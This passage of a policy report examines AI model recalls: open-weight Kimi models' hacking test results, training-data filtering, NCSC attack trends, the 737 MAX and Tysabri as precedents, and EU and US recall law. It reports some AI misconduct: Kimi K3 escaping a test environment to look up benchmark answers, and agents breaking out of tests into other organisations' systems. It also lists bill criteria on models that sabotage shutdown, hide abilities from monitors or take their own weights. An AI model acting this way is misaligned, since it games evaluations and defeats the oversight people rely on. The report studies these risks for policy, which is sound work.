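People with a copy can also leave out the classifiers and train away much of the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) regards the loss of control as permanent. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered its testers on two recent open models. A licence does not help much either, since criminals are unlikely to follow Moonshot's terms.

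Developers also cannot repair faults in copies of a model that other people hold. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could change the version it hosts, but not other copies of the weights, which were already public.

No supplier can withdraw an open model, which is why honest users like open models and governments worry about them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights over the summer and decided against it. A ban might have stopped American companies from publishing weights, but it could not have removed a Chinese model from computers around the world.

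### The British and American tests

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for the weights. The assessment covers two tests.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit, from triggering a crash to full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

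| Measure | Kimi K3 | Best closed US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited as far as full code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The closed models' ExploitBench average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2, which in June was the best open model at hacking, scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack on average.

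K3 was therefore well behind the closed models, especially at finishing an exploit. But it completed one whole network attack on its own, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended companies if somebody gave it initial access. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a separate evaluation, found K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions because it kept track of an attack and recovered from failed attempts more consistently.

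The joint assessment is preliminary and has several limits:

- **Few tests.** Moonshot's hosting arrangements restricted what the testers could run, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone.
- **Few attempts.** Ten runs give only a rough success rate. A model that really succeeds a quarter of the time would still complete one run or none about 24% of the time.
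- **An easy network.** It had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that its designers had built in. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the completed run does not show how reliably K3 could attack real companies.
- **Safeguards off.** The testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure the most these models could do. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

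The last limit affects how to read the whole table. An official deciding on a recall after a universal jailbreak needs the closed models' results without safeguards, since attackers would then have access to roughly those capabilities. But while the safeguards hold, an attacker may get more help from K3 than from a much stronger closed model that refuses.

### What a recall can still keep from attackers

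A recall reduces marginal risk only for tasks that the closed model can do and open ones cannot. In July, these probably included building a complete browser exploit, but not identifying the flaws in Amazon's report, which Moonshot's older Kimi K2.7 had already done. If the June bypass did no more than Anthropic said, recalling Fable 5 kept almost nothing from attackers. But if the bypass unlocked the full abilities of Mythos, the recall denied attackers abilities they could not have got from any model available to download.

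Some sceptics think open models have already made restrictions on closed ones much less useful. They seem right about ordinary attacks but too quick to generalise to the hardest ones. An article in Lawfare agreed with them that open models had become extremely useful for organising attacks. It cited tests in which Kimi K2.5 was competitive on structured security tasks with closed models released about two months earlier, but weaker at discovering and exploiting flaws. Exploitation was Anthropic's main reason for restricting Mythos.

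### How far behind the open models are

Recent estimates put the lag at three to seven months.

| Source | Date | Estimated lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Hacking tests |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | About 4.4 months | Length of task a model can complete |
| Epoch AI, cited by Mozilla | September 2026 | About 4 months | Index of general ability |
| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | 3 December 2026 | 93 days for Moonshot's latest model, 177 for Amazon's Ergo | Time taken to reach earlier frontier scores |

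AISI's estimate is the most relevant because it measures hacking. GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on long simulated attacks. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. It also warns that the result does not predict whether developers of open models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

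If the same lag applied to Fable 5, an open model would match it between early October 2026 and early January 2027. A recall in June could then keep its abilities from attackers for at most four to seven months. A recall that began three months after launch could do so for only one to four months.

The case for a recall weakens as open models catch up. In the invented example from the start of the report, leaving the model on caused 300 units of harm a week if the bypass was universal and 2 if it was narrow, while a recall caused 12. Suppose open models initially offer none of the same help, then close the gap over 26 weeks, so that the 300 falls steadily to zero. For about the first eight and a half weeks, a recall does less harm than leaving the model on if there is a 5% chance that the bypass is universal. After that it does more, even if nobody has learned anything new about the bypass.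 If officials know that the bypass is universal, the recall does less harm for almost 25 weeks.

Open models improve in jumps, so officials should reconsider a long recall whenever a strong new open model comes out. A recall may also slow open developers if they train on the closed model's answers, but the one case Anthropic has reported is not enough to estimate the delay.

### Removing hacking material from training

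Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training, mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for success.

As this training continued, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. For the open release, the company removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

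It then measured the effect on an internal test, using recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve full code execution against the usual defences. Constantin lists the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
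| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Much of the ability to hack seems to come with the ability to program, as Anthropic also found with Mythos Preview. A developer might have to make the model considerably worse at ordinary coding to remove most of its hacking ability.

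The scores do not prove that open models had caught up with the best closed ones. K3 solved a third of the tasks in Moonshot's internal test but achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, so Moonshot's test is probably much easier. Outsiders also cannot check it.

Even so, the filtering may have meaningfully reduced marginal risk. K3.1 Pro scored slightly lower than DeepSeek's model on this test, but without the filtering it would have scored higher and given attackers something they could not already download. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot said it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

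According to Maier, Moonshot justified the release by pointing to closed models that it considered more capable at hacking and that had been public for at least three months. This is a weak standard because the public gets those closed models with safeguards, whereas an attacker who has the weights can run K3.1 Pro without any. An open model can therefore give attackers a new ability even if it is less capable than the best closed models. The standard also permits more capability every time a closed developer releases a stronger model, so it would never rule out any particular level of danger.

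Restricting a model's capabilities through training has one clear advantage when the model cannot be recalled: the restriction stays with every copy. A model that never learned a skill well is probably harder to misuse than one that has the skill but was trained to refuse. Someone with the weights, the right data and enough computing power could still teach the model some of what Moonshot left out, but that takes more work than downloading a model that already has the skill.

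But defenders lose the same ability. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check old software that usually goes unreviewed, and the filtering presumably makes K3.1 Pro worse at this too. Anthropic can give vetted security teams a model with fewer safeguards and everyone else a stricter one. Moonshot cannot do that with a file anyone can copy, although it could keep an unfiltered version on its own servers for vetted users.

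An open developer can also delay publishing the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. During the delay, the company can still filter, change or withdraw the model, so outsiders can test it while their results can still affect the decision. Moonshot planned 11 days between K3's launch and the release of its weights. AISI scheduled its fuller tests for after that release, when it would be too late to withhold the weights over a bad result.

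### The models attackers use

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software that lets an AI model carry out the steps of an attack. Most of this software was written for security teams to test their own systems. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that attackers combined this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models.

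A recall would cut off resold access to the recalled model but would not affect open models. There seem to be no figures on how many attackers use each type. Attackers who lost resold access could switch to an open model, probably with little trouble if their attacks were simple.

The attacks the NCSC described were simple and exploited no new weaknesses. The agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. The tools made attackers faster and more persistent at a lower cost. Recalling the strongest closed model would have done little to stop these attackers, because they did not need its special abilities. But the NCSC also said such attacks are easy to detect, so it may have missed a careful attacker with a better model.

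Lower prices also make weaker models attractive. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal looking for any badly defended company might prefer 70 attempts with DeepSeek to one with Opus, at about the same total cost.

### Whether a delay helps defenders prepare

The best reply to the sceptics is that defenders can use the months before open models catch up. AISI describes this gap as preparation time, when people with access to the strongest closed models can fix flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards.

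There is some evidence that they are doing so. Software makers issued patches at record rates from June to late September, with no comparable rise in attacks over that time (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In November the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported the rise in AI-assisted attacks, so the period without a matching rise may have been short.

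Defenders may also gain less from each month than attackers do. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake, but a hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its network could shut itself down.

The preparation argument supports keeping a strong model from the public while defenders use it, as Project Glasswing did. It is much weaker support for a recall like June's, which took Mythos 5 away from defenders too. Open developers kept working during those weeks, so defenders lost part of their lead without being able to use it.

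The gap also reopens whenever closed models improve. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC announced "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved AISI's hardest simulated attack, which had no planted flaw. Closed models have consistently led AISI's hacking tests, so an open model with the same ability is probably some months away. The NCSC told organisations to use the time to expose fewer systems to the internet and cut their patching times to hours.

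## Recalls outside AI: the Boeing 737 MAX and the drug Tysabri

People on different sides of the argument about AI recalls have made comparisons with older industries. Stamos compared the June 2026 order with the grounding of an aircraft, but complained to Hendrix that Anthropic, unlike Boeing, had no written standard to meet. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, wanted developers to prove a model safe before release, as drug makers must, according to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026). But regulators also approve aircraft and drugs that later turn out to be dangerous, such as Boeing's 737 MAX, which the United States grounded in 2019, and the multiple sclerosis drug Tysabri, which its maker suspended in 2005.

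### Two crashes before a grounding

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Suspicion soon fell on MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicates that it is pitched up too steeply. A single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, and Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed.

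Eight days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, reminded pilots how to counter the fault. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December FAA staff predicted more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years in a future fleet of 4,800, assuming that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. The estimate appears in the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic majority.

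Spread evenly, that rate gives about a 2% chance of a crash among the 300 or so aircraft flying before Boeing's fix was due in July 2019. Waiting may have looked reasonable, but the estimate depended heavily on the guess about pilots. If ten in 100 failed to react, the chance would be nearer 17%. Boeing had reason to doubt the guess, because in a simulator in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the fault and called the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

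The second crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people. China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries grounded the aircraft within two days. On the evening of 12 March the FAA still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". Some of its engineers in Seattle disagreed. One engineer's rough estimate implied a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, but it never went through management review because it lacked detailed flight data, according to The Independent's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023).

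Boeing supplied the decisive evidence the next morning. It showed officials an overlay of the two flights' paths, which looked alike, and told them about a part from the wreckage that showed the wing flaps had been retracted. MCAS works only when the flaps are up, so it could have been active. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon. Politics may also have played some part, because President Trump had called for a grounding, as The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) describes.

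KTVZ (2023) reported that a government inspector later found the FAA had followed its usual practice of waiting for detailed data, but called its processes "outdated". The three-day wait in March does not seem to have caused any deaths. The decision to let the plane keep flying after the first crash was much worse, because grounding it in December would have prevented the second crash.

### The order and the twenty months after it

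The FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), is less than two pages long and sets out the evidence, the legal basis and the penalties for disobeying. Aircraft already in the air could land, and airlines could get permits to fly without passengers for repairs and tests. The FAA would lift the order once it was no longer needed to deal with an emergency. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

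When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, Boeing knew why, but nobody had a list of the repairs needed to get it flying again. Stamos was too generous in telling Hendrix that Boeing knows exactly what it has to do after a grounding. In November 2018, a Boeing official had guessed that the software fix would take about six weeks, and in June 2019 the FAA found a further risk that Boeing had to deal with. The FAA released its proposed design changes in August 2020, almost 17 months after the grounding, and gave the public 45 days to comment (FAA, 2021).

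The grounding ended on 18 November 2020. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020) lists what US airlines had to do before their aircraft could carry passengers:

- install new flight-control and display software
- adopt new procedures for the crew
- reroute some of the wiring that controls the tail
- test the sensors and make a trial flight
- follow stricter limits on flying with broken equipment

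They also had to retrain their pilots. For foreign aircraft, the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) accepted either the same changes or an alternative at least as safe.

Written rules had not kept the aircraft safe. In February 2019 a draft FAA review found that MCAS complied with them. A month later the FAA grounded the aircraft under an emergency power that does not require the maker to have broken a rule. Even with a written standard, Anthropic could meet every requirement and still face a recall.

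### Tysabri's suspension and return

Tysabri (natalizumab) is an antibody that stops immune cells from entering the brain and spinal cord. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sped up its approval in November 2004 because of very good one-year results from two trials, according to NEJM Clinician. About 1,100 multiple sclerosis patients had by then taken it for a year or more, according to a presentation by Katz, of the FDA's neurology division. Before the drug went on sale, doctors had not identified any cases of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare and often fatal brain infection, in people taking it.

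On 18 February 2005 Tysabri's manufacturer, Biogen Idec, gave the FDA preliminary information about PML in patients taking the drug. Ten days later the company suspended sales and stopped giving the drug to trial participants. The FDA's *Suspended Marketing of Tysabri (natalizumab)* reported one confirmed death and one further case to doctors and patients. Both patients had taken Tysabri for more than two years, along with another drug, interferon beta. A third case, also fatal, was later identified in a patient with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder.

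Three cases were enough to cause alarm because PML is so rare, and because a drug that keeps immune cells out of the brain could plausibly let an infection spread there. The FDA had no reports of PML in people taking interferon beta, but it did not know whether Tysabri was dangerous alone or only in combination with interferon beta. Biogen Idec acted before the cause was known.

Patients lost a drug that was about twice as effective as the alternatives at preventing relapses, according to California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri*. Jane Fallon, a patient interviewed by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, had relapsed, could no longer write with her right hand and could hardly walk. She had few treatments left to try and was happy to have Tysabri available again. Her case explains why some patients would accept a small risk of a fatal infection to get the drug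 back, though it does not show how many got worse without it.

The company reviewed the safety evidence and found no confirmed cases beyond the first three, according to a statement reprinted by Tysabri News (2006). In February 2006 the FDA let former trial patients resume treatment. An advisory committee voted unanimously in March for the drug's return, and the FDA agreed on 5 June. FDAnews (2006) reported that the agency acknowledged there would be more deaths.

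Tysabri returned to the market under a programme called TOUCH. Doctors, pharmacies, infusion centres and patients had to enrol, according to Xagena's *Relapsing multiple sclerosis*, and only authorised centres received the drug. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* limits the drug to patients whom other treatments had failed to help or who could not tolerate them, and who would take it without other drugs that alter the immune system. The FDA's *TYSABRI Risk Minimization Action Plan* explains that the programme was also meant to measure the risk. The FDA (2012) was later able to tell doctors that patients with antibodies to a particular virus were at greater risk, which allowed better-targeted precautions.

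### Five criteria, applied to AI

The two cases suggest that a sudden withdrawal is easier to defend if it has:

1. evidence linking the product to harm
2. a known standard
3. a named authority that explains its decision
4. stated conditions for return
5. some access for people who depend on the product

Neither case met all five on the first day.

| | 737 MAX | Tysabri | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
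| Harm known at the time | 346 deaths | One death and one further case | None made public |
| Who decided | The FAA | The maker, with the FDA's support | The Commerce Department |
| Official reasons published at the time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditions for return | Draft after almost 17 months | Published on its return | General promises, published on the models' return |
| Access during the recall | Repair and test flights | None for a year, then former trial patients | None for two weeks, then approved organisations (Mythos 5 only) |
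| Time out of use | 20 months | 15 months | About 18 days for Fable 5 |

**Evidence of harm.** Both products were withdrawn before anyone had proved the cause. The FAA's order cites only "the possibility of a shared cause". But both products had already killed people, and nobody has shown that the Fable 5 bypass hurt anyone. Requiring a victim before any AI recall would be too strict, since the first serious attack could do permanent damage. AI testers also don't need a victim to gather evidence, because they can repeat a jailbreak whenever they like and try it on harder targets, while crash investigators had to search wreckage for clues. Officials can therefore reasonably act on thin evidence for a few days, but they have less excuse than the FAA if the evidence is still thin weeks later.

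Acting too late may be a more common mistake with AI than acting too early. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept. But the collection includes only harmful incidents, so it can't show how often people switch off harmless systems.

The FDA allowed Tysabri back on the market because its benefits outweighed its risks for a defined group of patients. In June 2026 officials reportedly wanted AI safeguards that nobody could bypass, and under an equally strict rule Tysabri would never have returned. A standard for AI is also harder to keep current, because a jailbreak matters less once other models offer the same help, whereas a brain infection caused by one drug is just as serious if a second drug causes it too.

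Lutnick signed the June letter, so Anthropic knew who had made the decision, but it did not get a published explanation from a body with technical expertise, like the ones the FAA and FDA gave. Even those agencies relied on the manufacturers for the crucial facts. Biogen Idec passed on preliminary information and was later allowed to sell its drug again, whereas Boeing apparently kept its bad simulator result to itself. If AI developers expect a report to lead to an open-ended shutdown, they have a reason to withhold information, as Boeing apparently did.

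**Conditions for return.** The FAA repeatedly said it was following "a thorough process, not a prescribed timeline". That suits an aircraft that airlines will fly for decades, but a recall of 15 or 20 months would take up most of an AI model's useful life. It would also make little sense as a safety measure if open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, as AISI's estimate suggests. An AI regulator would need its tests ready before an emergency. Like the FAA, it could accept any alternative that is at least as safe. For example, it could set the share of skilled attacks that the safeguards must block and let the developer decide how to block them.

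**Access for those who depend on it.** Like trusted access, TOUCH, the programme that let Tysabri return, limits a risky product to registered users with a particular need for it. So when the government recalled Mythos 5, it withdrew a product that was already under similar restrictions. Fable 5's ordinary users had a weaker claim to an exemption, because most could do their work with Opus 4.8.

### Where the comparison breaks down

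A dangerous aircraft mostly kills the people inside it. The FAA's December estimate allowed for only five deaths on the ground for every 100 on board. Tysabri endangers the patient, who can weigh the risk of PML against the harm from the disease. The victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model that helped the attacker, and were never asked to accept the risk. So the FDA's willingness to accept some deaths does not apply directly to AI, even when users badly want a model back.

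Outsiders also benefit when defenders use a model to fix software that everyone relies on. This makes Tysabri a better comparison than the 737 MAX for Mythos 5. A grounding costs airlines a lot of money and strands passengers, but most passengers can take another aircraft that is just as safe. Withdrawing an effective drug can make its patients sicker, and withdrawing a defensive tool can leave software unprotected, so in both cases the regulator has to weigh one safety risk against another.

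Attackers also adapt to get around repairs. With a faulty sensor, engineers can estimate how often it will fail and check that a repair works. But a jailbreak that nobody has used for months may appear in hundreds of attacks the week after somebody shares it, so a period without attacks is weak evidence of safety. Testers have to try to defeat the repaired safeguard, and keep trying after the model returns to service. Attackers can also switch to other models, so a recall removes only part of the risk, whereas grounding the 737 MAX removed all the risk of another MCAS crash.

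The weakest part of the FAA's estimate was its guess about how pilots would behave. An estimate of the danger from a jailbreak consists almost entirely of guesses about human behaviour, including the behaviour of people trying to hide what they do. Officials should therefore trust a figure like "a 5% chance of a universal bypass" even less than the FAA should have trusted its own estimate.

Publishing a fault is also safer for aircraft and drugs than for AI models. Once pilots knew about MCAS, they could prepare for it, and once doctors had read the FDA's warning, they could watch for early signs of PML. A published jailbreak helps attackers, and switching off the model does not fully solve this, because the same prompts may work on other models.

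That is a reason to keep the prompts secret, but most of what the FAA published carries no such danger. Commerce could have named the kind of task the bypass unlocked, the tests officials had run and the result that would end the recall. For the secret part, it could have published a cryptographic hash of its evidence on 12 June, as Anthropic does for unpatched flaws. A court or congressional committee that later saw the file in private could check that officials had the same evidence when they gave the order.

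## Laws and bills that say when a model may be withdrawn

In June 2026, no American AI law required Commerce to publish any of this or specified when officials could withdraw a model, so Lutnick relied on export controls. The European Union had passed such a law, but its recall power took effect only in August. Two American proposals have appeared since the shutdown: the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, and a bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress until Politico published it in October. The practical questions about each are who may order a withdrawal, what evidence and procedure the order requires, how it is reviewed, and how the model can return to use.

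### What existing laws require

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, asks four similar questions about any arrangement for stopping a machine:

1. What is it technically possible to stop?
2. Who has the authority to stop it?
3. What evidence justifies stopping it?
4. Whose knowledge counts in that decision?

The rules for stopping an escalator are simple. Anyone may press the red button, and seeing somebody trapped is enough evidence. People may still fail to act. In February 2026, a man got caught at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston. Riders went past him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later.

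Withdrawing a hosted model is usually technically easy too. Anthropic switched off both of its models in one evening. The June dispute was about the other three questions. Commerce took its authority from a law meant for another purpose, the two sides disagreed about what Amazon's evidence proved, and nobody had settled whether officials should believe Amazon, Anthropic or the government's own testers.

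Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. Only seven contain a binding rule about stopping: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's law on AI. This count slightly understates how common such rules are in law, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on much the same problem, companion chatbots, and another twelve are international texts, standards or company policies, few of which could bind anyone. Seven of the remaining fifteen have a binding rule.

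Most of the seven would have been little use against a jailbreak of Fable 5, though. California's law requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has removed the system's ability to label AI-made content. The Chinese measures mostly concern illegal content and chatbots that imitate people. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent death or injury. This could be quick, but it leaves nobody clearly in charge.

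Vietnam's law goes furthest, requiring developers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and allowing the authorities to require a suspension or recall. But only the EU has a binding rule for general-purpose models, rather than for the systems and services that companies build on them. Perez found no instrument that specifies who may allow a stopped system to restart, or on what evidence.

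### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez's study of 1,213 AI incidents, about 80% of which nobody stopped, drew on a public database of reported harms and left out 187 incidents in which AI was incidental. In the 241 incidents with a stop, it came from:

- a private organisation, such as the developer (76)
- a government agency (58)
- a court (41)
- a platform or cloud provider (34)
- an automatic cut-off in the system itself (32)

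In 632 of the 972 cases without a stop, Perez judged that a stop would have been possible if somebody had built the technology or held the legal power. Perez classed the gap as legal in 506 of those cases. That figure depends heavily on the decision to count harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, although reliable screening of such content is not technically feasible either, so it may support new laws less strongly than it seems to. The gap was legal in only 20% of cases for physical harms and 14% for systems that act autonomously.

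Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of classification without seeing each other's answers. They agreed in 80% of cases on what, if anything, had stopped the system. But most incidents have the same answer, and Perez's agreement statistics imply that two coders assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 63% of the time. The models agreed in only 60% of cases on whether a stop would have been feasible.

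Perez resolved the disagreements using rules fixed in advance and personally decided those involving physical harm or autonomous systems. This process does not catch cases where both models made the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were hard or important, and changed five. The error rate is probably lower among easier cases, but nobody has measured it.

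A system recorded as "no stop" may still have been withdrawn later, because Perez counts a stop only if it interrupts the harm. For example, Perez records a security robot that ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall as never stopped, although the mall docked its robots within days. Many recalls come after a first harm, so the 80% figure is a poor measure of how often companies or governments withdraw dangerous products.

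### The EU's power to recall a model

Under the AI Act, the European Commission and its AI Office have powers over general-purpose models that build on one another:

1. An independent scientific panel can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level (Article 90).
2. The Commission can demand documents and information from the developer (Article 91).
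3. If those are not enough, or after an alert, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it use outside experts and request access to the source code.
4. The Commission can tell the developer to meet its obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).

Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" these measures, but Perez points out that a request, once made, binds the developer. A developer that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing to provide information or access, but the official text, the European Commission's *Article 101*,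 sets the same 3% limit for those failures.

The European Commission's *Article 93* leaves unclear how much evidence the Commission needs to order a recall. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The next line, on recalls, has no such condition. A recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate", like every other measure in the article. Read literally, the article lets the Commission recall a model on less evidence than it needs to make the developer improve a filter. The EU's courts would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. The preamble, as reprinted by Springlex (2024), also lists recall among the ways of enforcing a developer's obligations, which suggests that the developer should have breached an obligation before the Commission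 orders a recall.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the European Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. Most disputes will probably end in a similar way, since the Commission describes compliance talks as its "first tool of choice".

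Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The preamble's safeguards for a recall come from Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which normally gives a company at least ten working days to be heard before the authority acts. In urgent cases the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards.

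The Act has no rule on how a recalled model can return to the market. A developer could presumably offer binding commitments to get its model back, but Article 93 provides for such commitments before the Commission orders a measure, when it can still decide not to act.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission seems to have used only the mildest of them so far. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about AI agents that had got out of a test and into another organisation's systems.

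In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents of this kind. According to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research. There is no public sign of a recall or other measure under Article 93.

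A lack of staff may also hold the Commission back. Christoph says the unit that oversees the riskiest models is small, and cites a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small team that had to judge a jailbreak within days would depend heavily on what the developer told it.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice, in which they promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model themselves if its risks are not acceptable. But the developer decides which risks are acceptable, and in June Anthropic thought Fable 5's risks were acceptable.

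### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems. The bill had not become law by early October, when Perez wrote about it.

The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If that revenue must come from a single model, no model could qualify in the year of its launch. That would exclude Fable 5, which was three days old when Commerce acted. The threshold presumably refers to revenue from all of a company's large models. The Department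 of Homeland Security could clarify this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down completely. Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. These resemble the targeted corrections that O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to prepare. The department would have to take into account that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

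The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use its switch, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. But the Secretary would first have to find that a "covered incident" had occurred. That means one of four things:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
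- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- The model hides an ability, intention or action from the mechanisms that monitor it or could shut it down.
- The model escapes control, which covers pursuing a goal nobody intended, changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights.

Under the bill, incidents during red-teaming or other structured tests don't count. This protects developers who look for problems, but it may exclude the incident that prompted the bill, which began in a test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so an escape from that environment might still count, though the text isn't explicit.

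An order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order affected them, and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would verify this and report to Congress on the finding behind the order, but it would not have to publish its reasons. Non-public information it got from companies would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

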